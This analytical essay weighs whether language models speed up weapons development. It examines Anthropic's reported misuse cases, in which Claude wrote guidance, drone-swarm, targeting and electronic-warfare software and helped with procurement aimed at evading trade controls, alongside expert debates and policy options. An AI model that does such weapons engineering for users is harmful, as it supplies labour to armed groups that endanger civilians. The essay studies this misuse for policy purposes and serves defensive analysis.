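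The value of such help depends on what was slowing the cell down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs four weeks to build a rocket and one week to work out why the last one failed. If Claude cuts the diagnosis to a day, the cycle shrinks from 35 days to 29, enough for about two more tests a year. A correct diagnosis could matter much more than the six days saved if it makes the next rocket work. But nobody has published what Claude answered, or whether it was right.

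The same software skill was also more useful in some of the three programmes than in others. The Houthis, who control northern Yemen, already assemble short-range rockets locally, so good guidance code could plausibly improve a rocket they have. But Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told the Associated Press that the Houthis have nowhere near the production or technical capabilities to build the hypersonic vehicle, and that American hypersonic missiles are still being tested. The only one of the three that the cell is known to have flown has the most accessible hardware. That fits the view that hardware held back the others, although the cell may simply have started with the easiest.

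Ball also pointed out that the Houthis already have Iranian-made anti-ship missiles that can correct their course in flight. He thinks they probably want to depend less on shipments from Iran. If so, Claude's help could matter even if the cell's rocket is no better than an imported one, since a group that makes its own weapons is harder to disarm with an embargo. A measure of uplift based only on the weapon's performance would not include this benefit.

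Anthropic did not identify the users. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons, given the production capabilities it had built up during the war. He didn't quite deny that anyone used Claude, and he has an obvious interest in presenting Houthi weapons as home-grown. It is hard to see who else could test-fire a guided rocket in that territory undisturbed, but the link to the Houthis remains an inference.

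The ban probably did not end the work. Anthropic says that banning every account it could link to an actor "shut down the whole operation" in the development cases, but it also has evidence that the Yemeni cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) concludes that some of the group's capabilities survived. The cell has lost Claude's help with programming but still has the toolkit, and whether it can improve the toolkit unaided depends on how much its members learned while building it.

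### The Russian drone-swarm team

The Russian team set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers rather than a state organisation, with ties to a regional university and a mix of civilian and military work. Anthropic could not verify their claim that the Ministry of Defence and two Russian technology programmes funded them. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work.

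Claude wrote and tested code directly in the team's project files. The work covered nearly all the software a drone swarm needs, including coordination between drones, terminal guidance by camera, detecting other drones and locating their operators, and low-level code for the electronics. It also included the small onboard language model meant to decide when to attack. The team trained a separate vision model on combat footage from Ukraine to classify what it detected as enemy or friendly. "Person" was one of the possible targets, and the demonstration missions used real places near the front.

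The project started in mid-May 2026, so it lasted about three and a half months at most. In that time the team got as far as hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real electronics run the code while a computer simulates the flight. This goes beyond an ordinary simulation because it can reveal that a program runs too slowly on the actual chip or that two devices don't communicate properly. It doesn't test how the aircraft behaves in wind, how vibration affects the camera, or whether the vision model recognises anything through smoke. Anthropic does not report that any of the drones flew.

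The swarm also might not have worked as planned. GovAI says small models can't handle complex decisions, and choosing whom to attack in a war zone is one. Writing code that lets a small model give an order to attack is fairly easy, but getting the model to give the order only when it should is much harder, and a bench test would hardly measure that. The case is worrying partly because a team that doesn't much care about mistakes could still fly such a drone.

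Claude's role seems different from its role in Yemen. The Russians did technical freelance work for a living and could probably have written at least some of this software themselves, but they lacked the time, and perhaps the range of specialists, to write all of it. Building a swarm requires knowledge of vision, radio, control and chip design, and a small freelance team is unlikely to have an expert in each. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without Claude, and freely available drone software may account for some of the project's impressive speed.

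### Paperwork, plans and purchases

The other four cases produced mostly documents and planning software, which are more typical of what large states do than a rocket launch is.

A user in China, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, worked on a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for the Chinese navy and a specification for the system's fire control, the logic that aims and times the response. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next one. Claude also wrote pieces of the fire-control software and a plan for testing it, and used public information to compare the system with American ones.

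Approval of the specification would have moved the project on to certification and operational testing, so the weapon was still far from finished. Anthropic credits Claude with shortening the timetable for the documents and the reviews. This could be a real gain for a state, since Steckler found that both bureaucracy and technical problems delayed American drones. The size of the gain depends on where the delays were. Writing a proposal in a week instead of a month changes little if it then waits six months for an official to review it.

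Another user in China built software for electronic warfare, which uses radio waves to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's radars and communications. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It estimated what an opponent's radars could see, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and planned jamming missions over several days. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, air-defence batteries and a command bunker. Anthropic assesses that the user was a defence researcher, and it found links to the Academy of Military Sciences, a research institution of the Chinese military.

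This software covers the targeting step of the kill chain. It doesn't locate targets, though large fixed sites such as air bases hardly need locating. Its output can be only as good as its input figures, such as how an enemy radar responds to jamming. A state's intelligence services may have measured these, whereas Claude could at best repeat public estimates. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the software in an exercise or an operation. The user also ran a separate language model on an internal network and connected it to the software, so losing Claude would not have left them without a model.

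Only one of the six cases centres on procurement. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to research suppliers, write to them in three languages and draft Russian government tender documents. The goods included precision sensors, materials for space hardware and oxygen systems for aircrew. The user also worked on a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit, so not all of the work was for weapons, and Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for every order.

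Claude, using tools that operate a web browser, took over much of a clerk's job, such as collecting prices for about 40 items per tender. A language model can't make a scarce sensor, but it can send more enquiries than a clerk could and keep track of the answers. That helps with a parts shortage when willing sellers are hard to find, but not when nobody will sell. The user's briefings described the aim as evading European trade controls, so at least some of the difficulty was legal. At least one order had reportedly shipped, but the user was relying on an existing import chain, so this doesn't show that Claude made the difference.

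The last user, also in China, led a three-person team that wrote intelligence briefings on directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with concentrated energy such as microwaves. The team wanted to identify the supplier of a key component in a foreign weapon so that it could copy the weapon and work out how to counter it. Claude helped search public sources, estimate how likely each possible supplier was, and write up the results, including a 23-page report for senior leaders. The user evidently knew intelligence work, since the team used formal methods borrowed from Western intelligence agencies. However well presented, the conclusion about the supplier was still a guess, and building a working copy takes much more than knowing a component's name.

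A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic counts among its cyber cases, targeted drone technology. The hackers used Claude throughout. They stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and email from at least two makers of drone components, then spent several days reverse-engineering the vision system's design. The theft suggests that tested software still has a value that newly generated code lacks, because the hackers would have had little reason to steal the kit if a language model could easily write vision software as good as a proven product. They may have had other motives, though, such as learning how to defeat the system.

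### Did Claude replace labour or create ability?

Anthropic says that the actors in the four development cases worked on firmware and hardware "with which they already had expertise and to which they had access". The simplest reading is that Claude saved labour for people who could already build weapons. If so, the cases do not support the fear that a model will turn a novice into a weapons maker.

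But the remark only covers expertise with the hardware. The Yemeni cell may have had competent rocket builders and no one who could program guidance. In that case, Claude would have supplied a missing skill rather than just saved time, and the group could have used it because it already had everything else. In the chain of probabilities, better software adds the most percentage points to the chance of success for a group like this.

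Anthropic says the cell used Claude "in place of" human engineers, which could mean that the cell couldn't find a guidance engineer it trusted. In that case, software was plausibly the bottleneck until Claude removed it. The wording could also mean that the cell had engineers but preferred something faster, so that Claude saved it wages and some weeks of work.

Opinions differ just as much about what people could build without AI. In a short post, *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers to expect more such cases because AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". One reader, Clive Robinson, replied in the comments that a basic guidance system of this kind is a group project for second-year undergraduates, and that nobody needs AI to build one when so much open-source code exists. He offered little evidence, and a student rocket that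 flies straight can't necessarily home in on a target. Even if he is right about the difficulty, an armed group in Yemen may not be able to recruit people with that training.

The absence of novices from the six cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 20 skilled teams ask a model for help with weapons. Most of the novices ask a few vague questions, and the company investigates 1% of the novices, or ten. The teams work for months and leave long records, and the company investigates 30% of them, or six. If it then publishes the most striking cases, it might well report six teams and no novices, although novices made up 98% of those asking. The published cases would look the same whether the model had been useless to the novices or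 had helped a few without anyone noticing.

The same report's cyber cases allow a rough comparison. Anthropic argues there that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a case in which two people, apparently undergraduates in China, ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. None of the weapons cases resembles this, probably because a cyberattack is almost entirely software, so a model can do nearly all the work, while a weapons builder still needs a rocket. Undergraduates may be skilled hackers, though, and Anthropic's claim that such attacks would recently have taken a whole team is its own judgement.

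The biological cases resemble the weapons cases more closely. Anthropic presents five in which working scientists used its models in ways that could support biological weapons, though it does not claim that they intended harm. These cases too mostly show what a model does for people with training and a laboratory, but Anthropic was more worried about such people and may have looked harder for them.

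Outside analysts tend to say that language models speed up targeting work. In the separate case of the Iran-linked account that compiled handbooks on American naval forces, Nikita Shah of the think tank CSIS said that Iran was using AI "to enhance the way they already operate". CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* also quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who thinks it is getting much harder for American forces to hide what they are doing. Both can be right, because AI can speed up the collation of public data on ships and aircraft, which used to be slow. Anthropic, describing its tests of weapons and targeting skills, says that improving any step of the kill chain has typically required expert human labour. For a group short of experts, saving their labour has much the same effect as creating a new ability.

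None of the cases measures how much effort Claude saved. Anthropic can count versions and pages, but it has no similar group that worked without Claude, and it sees only what users typed and uploaded. It concedes that it saw little of the Yemeni programme as a whole. A workshop problem that the cell never mentioned would not appear in the record, so the record is bound to overstate software's share of the project. The users worked with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos or Fable models that Anthropic considers more capable, so the cases don't show what its strongest models could have added.

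Language models are probably becoming more useful to people building weapons. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company's models would have been worse a year earlier at improving the software on a drone or a missile. The simulated tests of guidance software are consistent with his statement, but they also come from Anthropic. Nobody outside the company has been able to check the six cases against the original conversations.

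### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Google have regularly published accounts of misuse, but neither seems to have disclosed a comparable case of weapons engineering. The closest is probably that of the sentry rifle's builder, who had posted his work online himself and whom OpenAI cut off.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Their activities included scams, cyberattacks, covert influence operations, and authoritarian governments' efforts to control their populations or coerce other states. OpenAI found that such actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. This fits the interpretation that people in Anthropic's cases used the models to save labour, but OpenAI was describing propagandists and hackers, not engineers,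 and the models available a year ago. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) still describes this kind of work, such as a network that used ChatGPT to invent American and Chinese immigrant personas and automate their social media accounts.

Google also found in January 2025 that government-backed hacking groups had used its Gemini model to research targets and develop malware, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Chinese groups had looked into American military organisations, among others. This intelligence gathering could eventually serve a weapons programme, but it isn't weapons development.

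People building weapons may also use models other than Claude, despite the lack of disclosures. That lack may be because they prefer Claude for programming, or because Anthropic looked harder. Anthropic described conventional weapons as a new category in 2026, after three threat reports in 2025, so such work could have gone unreported there for some time too. Nobody has a comparable view of how open-weight models are used on private computers.

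The builders may also use models from more than one company. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some actors use different models at different stages. If the Yemeni cell did this, Anthropic's account understates what language models contributed overall, and Claude was easier to replace than the account suggests.

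### The bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, who acted alone, had shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and other details of his plan. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a game-changer and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

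OpenAI replied that the information was already public and that ChatGPT had also warned against illegal activity. This doesn't contradict the sheriff's statement, because the sheriff was talking about whether the driver used ChatGPT, and OpenAI about how much it added to what he could have found elsewhere. The driver was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, so he was a poor example of a novice. Despite his training, the explosion did little damage to the hotel.

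On 17 May a car bomb destroyed much of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four other people. In a court filing the next month, the FBI said that records from an AI chat application, which officials did not name, showed he had researched how to make powerful explosions. Officials presented the records as evidence of his preparations, not as proof that he needed the application to build the bomb. People had made large vehicle bombs for decades before chatbots existed.

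In the same filing, prosecutors accused a second man of supplying a large quantity of an explosive ingredient. They also alleged that he had stayed with the bomber for about two weeks and experimented with him in a garage. The second man died in custody before he could be tried. If the allegations were true, the bomber had another person's help in getting material and running experiments.

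## What do experts think the limiting factor is, and what follows for controls?

A government that wants to protect people from home-made weapons can pressure AI companies, restrict the trade in parts, or spend money on defences. Its choice depends partly on what it thinks the builders lack. Some experts think they lack expertise, while others point to data or industrial capacity. Still others think attackers lack very little, because cheap drones and small AI models are already dangerous enough. Some of the disagreement arises because the experts have different weapons and attackers in mind.

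### Scarce experts

Anthropic thinks expert labour used to be the scarce part and that language models now supply it, although materials still limit many groups. Its misuse cases are its best evidence. The main objections are that nobody has measured how much Claude added, and that the software may never have been very hard to write.

After finding the misuse, the company added classifiers to block requests connected with weapons development. It admits that the classifiers will make mistakes because the same engineering has peaceful uses, but it would rather deploy imperfect ones and improve them than do nothing about the risk. It also wants research into safer open-weight models and for democracies to protect their lead in chips and chipmaking equipment.

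These measures affect different attackers. Chip controls can slow down a state that wants to train its own advanced model, but they do little about an armed group, which can download a model someone else trained and run it with far less computing power. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models and competes with the Chinese developers of open ones. That is a good reason to want independent tests, although reporting that weapons builders used its own product is bad publicity for the company.

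### Small models on ordinary hardware

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy has concentrated on the wrong models. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, singled out models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

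The vision models on Ukrainian drones have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models, and run on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. A rule based on training compute would not cover them. It also would not cover a model trained on another of Gupta and Reddie's examples, a Chinese dataset for recognising radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

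Gupta and Reddie also describe how easily such rules can be abandoned. The US Commerce Department issued a broad framework for controlling chips and models in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw it. In December the government allowed sales of high-end chips to approved customers in China. Gupta and Reddie argue that because no one had defined exactly what danger the rules should prevent, the government could drop them without showing that it was safe to do so.

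This argument is convincing as a criticism of compute thresholds, but less so as an answer to the bottleneck question. Somebody has to write the code that trains a small vision model and connects its output to the drone's controls. The Russian drone-swarm team trained its own vision model and had Claude write most of the software around it. So a large model can do much of the engineering for a weapon whose key component is a small model.

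Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponisation covers this kind of engineering. It includes AI systems that "materially facilitate" harm by reducing the skill, time or resources required, which fits Claude's work for the Yemeni cell. They exclude systems that would first need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model repurposed to find military targets. But if a language model can do most of the retraining, more systems become easy to convert. So even under their definition, the danger from small models depends partly on how capable large language models are.

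Gupta and Reddie would replace fixed thresholds with continuous tests of what AI systems can do, such as recognising a target when sensors degrade. A government standards body would run the tests, so that companies don't assess their own systems, and officials would use the results to decide which chips, data or software to control. They concede that compute still matters and that developers could learn to game the tests. A harder problem is that even if a test proved a small vision model dangerous, the government might have nothing practical to restrict, because a great many people can train one.

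### Drones that need little new technology

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that small autonomous drones could soon become weapons of mass destruction. He thinks they are "held back more by ethics and military opportunity cost" than by engineering. In his account, armies still use human pilots mainly because a battlefield drone has to tell enemies from friends and cope with camouflage and decoys, which an attacker who doesn't care who dies would not need it to do.

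The models' low scores against camouflaged and evasive vehicles in Anthropic's simulated tests are therefore little comfort to people who aren't hiding.

Choussat doubts that controls on parts would work, because the components are ordinary consumer goods that sanctions have failed to keep from Russia, and drones have so many legitimate uses that there is no obvious place to intervene. Language models barely feature in his argument, though he expects the United States and China to get fully autonomous drones first, partly because they have advanced AI to help with military research.

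Readers who discussed the essay online objected that anyone who wants to kill at random already has simpler means. They also argued that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers and that intelligence services watch them closely, so they would struggle to hide a long development programme. Groups that govern territory could manage more, but they also have more to lose from retaliation. One reader added that drones have been much better at denying ground to an enemy than at projecting power, so weak states may want them mostly as a deterrent.

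Choussat agreed that terrorists wouldn't be the first to get such weapons. He expects them to obtain finished ones once armies produce them in bulk, much as the Houthis obtained Iranian attack drones. His critic replied that the components are commodities but the software is complex and takes many rounds of testing. If the critic is right, a language model that writes and debugs code removes part of the remaining obstacle. But groups that obtain finished weapons, as Choussat expects, won't need to write any software.

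Choussat describes integration as the only barrier left, which understates how large a barrier it is. In Anthropic's office test, four of the five parts were good, but the system didn't work. A few crude drones clearly need no new technology, but there is much weaker evidence that anyone is close to a swarm that could threaten a city.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Experts had a similar argument before today's language models existed. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, recalls making the short film *Slaughterbots* with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, tiny drones select and kill people, including members of Congress and students. It premiered at a UN meeting in November 2017.

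Paul Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, replied the next month. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which reprints the opening of his article, he calls the film "very much science fiction". He didn't mean that the technology was impossible. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him as saying that the means of turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons were "already too ubiquitous to stop". He disputed four other assumptions:

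- that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- that no defence against them would work
- that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists
- that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks

On defences, he wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

Russell and three colleagues answered in January 2018. Their main argument, reproduced in part in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was that a few people can launch any number of weapons that need no supervision, whereas each ordinary weapon needs an operator. They expected autonomous drones to become cheaper than assault rifles, and thought that Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion could buy millions of them if a black market existed. They were also pessimistic about defences because, by their figures,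 British countermeasures against German bombers were at most 1.5% effective after nine months of the Blitz.

In effect, the two sides disagreed about the bottleneck. Russell and his colleagues thought it was the human operator, so removing the operator would make a decisive difference. Scharre thought attackers would still lack the supply of weapons and the organisation to use them.

Later events support parts of both arguments. Small armed drones have gone into mass production, as Russell expected. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites Vladimir Putin's claim that Russia made 1.5 million drones in a year. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled and didn't really work together. He expects cooperating swarms to develop over several decades.

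Russell expected autonomous weapons to arrive much sooner than they did. He says that all the component technologies existed by 2015 and would have been easy to combine. His robotics colleagues predicted "18 months, tops", while arms-control campaigners spoke of 20 to 30 years. As evidence that such weapons now exist, he cites a UN report that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. That wording leaves open whether a person chose the targets. Some weapons do select their own targets in narrow conditions, but Russia and Ukraine have had strong reasons to replace their drone pilots and, after more than four years of full-scale war, mostly haven't. Combining the components was evidently harder than Russell thought.

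He may also have underestimated how often autonomous weapons fail together. He argues that an 80% success rate is adequate by military standards, and that an army that wants a higher rate can send three weapons instead of one. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). But three drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

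Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up fairly well, since nothing like the attacks in the film seems to have happened. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* said that no one seemed to be publicly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they were neither easy to make nor very useful. A military programme could be secret, however, which weakens this evidence.

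Scharre's confidence in governments looks less justified. The Houthis have advanced missiles despite an embargo, and War on the Rocks describes a rebel attack on Russian bases in Syria with drones that used satellite navigation to fly to a preset target. Neither side was clearly right about defences. Nets similar to Scharre's chicken wire now cover miles of Ukrainian road, and most first-person-view drones fail to reach their targets, but the rest still do enormous damage.

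### Data and large states

The Carnegie AI Safety newsletter essay *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* considers future drones with a language model on board. The model would direct separate programs for vision, navigation and flight, and could run a whole mission. Cheap guidance units have so far helped weaker armies against stronger ones. The essay argues that language models could reverse this, because the quality of a model's decisions is limited by the information it receives.

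The United States and China have far more of that information. American satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies collect it constantly, and in 2024 the Maven system drew on 179 live feeds. A smaller state could copy the drones and download a model but would still lack a comparable supply of data. The essay suggests that with this data, drones already waiting in enemy airspace could strike within minutes of a detection instead of hours.

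This fits the earlier evidence that armed groups lack sensors more than they lack analysis. The essay is still speculative, since GovAI doesn't expect today's frontier models to fit on most drones for at least a year, and jamming could stop satellite information from reaching the drone. Superpowers also aren't the only ones with a data advantage, as Ukraine's combat footage shows, and an attacker doesn't need satellites to find a building that appears on ordinary maps.

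Large states don't always turn their advantages into better weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that in most tactical revolutions, working out how to use a technology has mattered more than getting it first. Ukraine's approvals are much quicker than the Pentagon's, so it probably learns this faster.

GovAI adds that American companies' safeguards and closed models make work harder for people developing drones for the US military. The best open-weight models come from China, so the military may have to choose between Chinese models and worse American ones. GovAI suggests that companies consider giving vetted defence firms coding tools with fewer restrictions, while closely monitoring how America's adversaries use such tools. Language models must be useful to professional drone developers if losing them puts those developers at a disadvantage.

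### An estimate from biology

The clearest attempt to quantify uplift is in biology. In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

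Over ten years, those rates imply about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic without the model and 14% with it. The fivefold increase isn't comparable to the results of an uplift trial, because it can include more attempts as well as a better chance of success in each. The estimate also depends on how well a written test predicts laboratory work. The later laboratory trial found no clear gain, so the experts may have read too much into a test score, although skilled people are more likely than novices to cause a large epidemic.

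Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by spring 2025. The experts were wrong about the speed of progress, which is a reason to be careful with their other estimates, although it doesn't show whether 1.5% is too high or too low.

The experts estimated that safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would remove about nine tenths of the increase, bringing their median estimate down to 0.4%. DNA screening applies to a material that few companies make and most attackers would have to order. Small drones have no equivalent control, because ordinary shops sell their parts.

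There seems to be no comparable public survey about conventional weapons. A useful one would specify the attacker and the weapon. For example, it could ask how likely an armed group without a state sponsor is to field a guided rocket of its own design within five years, with and without access to a language model. Without such a survey, it is hard to tell whether experts who seem to disagree strongly would give very different probabilities.

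### Matching controls to the problem

Each diagnosis suggests a different control, with a different weakness if the diagnosis is wrong. The newsletter essay proposes no control and only raises the question of whether the laws of war can cope, so the table's entry for data is an inference from its argument.

| What is scarce | Control that fits | What it misses if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
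| Expert labour | Safeguards and classifiers; limits on open-weight models | Builders who could write the code anyway, or who buy finished guidance units |
| Parts and materials | Export controls | Groups with plenty of parts that lacked only software |
| Little, because small models are enough | Tests of abilities; controls on data and specialised software | Teams that use a large model to build the small one |
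| Little, because cheap drones are enough | Physical defences; early limits on proliferation | Help with other weapons, and with finding people |
| Data, industry and organisation | Protection of military data; rules for states | Small groups attacking fixed or well-documented targets |

However, a control doesn't have to target the bottleneck. In the invented chain of probabilities, where the whole project had a 0.36% chance of success, halving the chance at any stage, strong or weak, halves the total to 0.18%. The bottleneck is where help is most useful to the builders, but a government needs to know where it can reduce the builders' chances by the largest fraction, and whether they have another way to complete that stage.

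Open-weight models are such an alternative. In an invented example, a group's chance of getting working guidance software is 0.9 with the best closed model, 0.6 with an open-weight model and 0.3 with neither. If every closed developer blocked weapons work perfectly, the group's chance would fall to 0.6. It would fall to 0.3 only if no suitable open-weight model existed either. Safeguards on closed models therefore become less useful as open-weight models catch up. Limits on open-weight models have to be in place before release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Those limits would also affect the researchers and small firms that depend on such models.

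Classifiers can also flag mostly innocent people, because few users are building weapons. Suppose a million people ask a model about drone software and 100 of them are building weapons. A classifier that catches 90% of the builders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 builders and about 10,000 innocent people. Blocking everyone it flagged would annoy many hobbyists and farmers. Looking at an account's work over several weeks should separate the groups better than judging single requests, but this takes investigators and reduces users' privacy.

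Export controls are more promising for long-range missiles than for small drones. Even for missiles, they mostly cause delay, as imports by the Houthis and Russia show.

Physical defences work regardless of how the attacker got the weapon, so they are attractive to a government unsure which diagnosis is right. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher, wants governments to fund the research now so that they can produce anti-drone systems quickly when they need them. He points out that secret military equipment can't be spread over cities or carried in police cars, and suggests many small grants to find cheaper ideas. Choussat also favours early investment but doubts that it will be enough. Jamming does little against a drone that needs no radio link, and other defences are hard to extend over a whole city.

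An international agreement could reduce the supply of finished weapons. Russell describes a compromise that advocates and opponents of a ban discussed in 2019. It would set a minimum weight and explosive payload to prohibit small autonomous weapons aimed at people, but leave large states free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The precedent is an 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles under 400 grams, which states still roughly observe. Choussat expects terrorists to get small weapons that are smuggled or passed to allies, and there would be far fewer of these if armies never made them in bulk. Russell fears that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons and that a black market would emerge. The treaty would also do little about people who build their own weapons from hobby drones, the group for whom a language model's help with software might matter.
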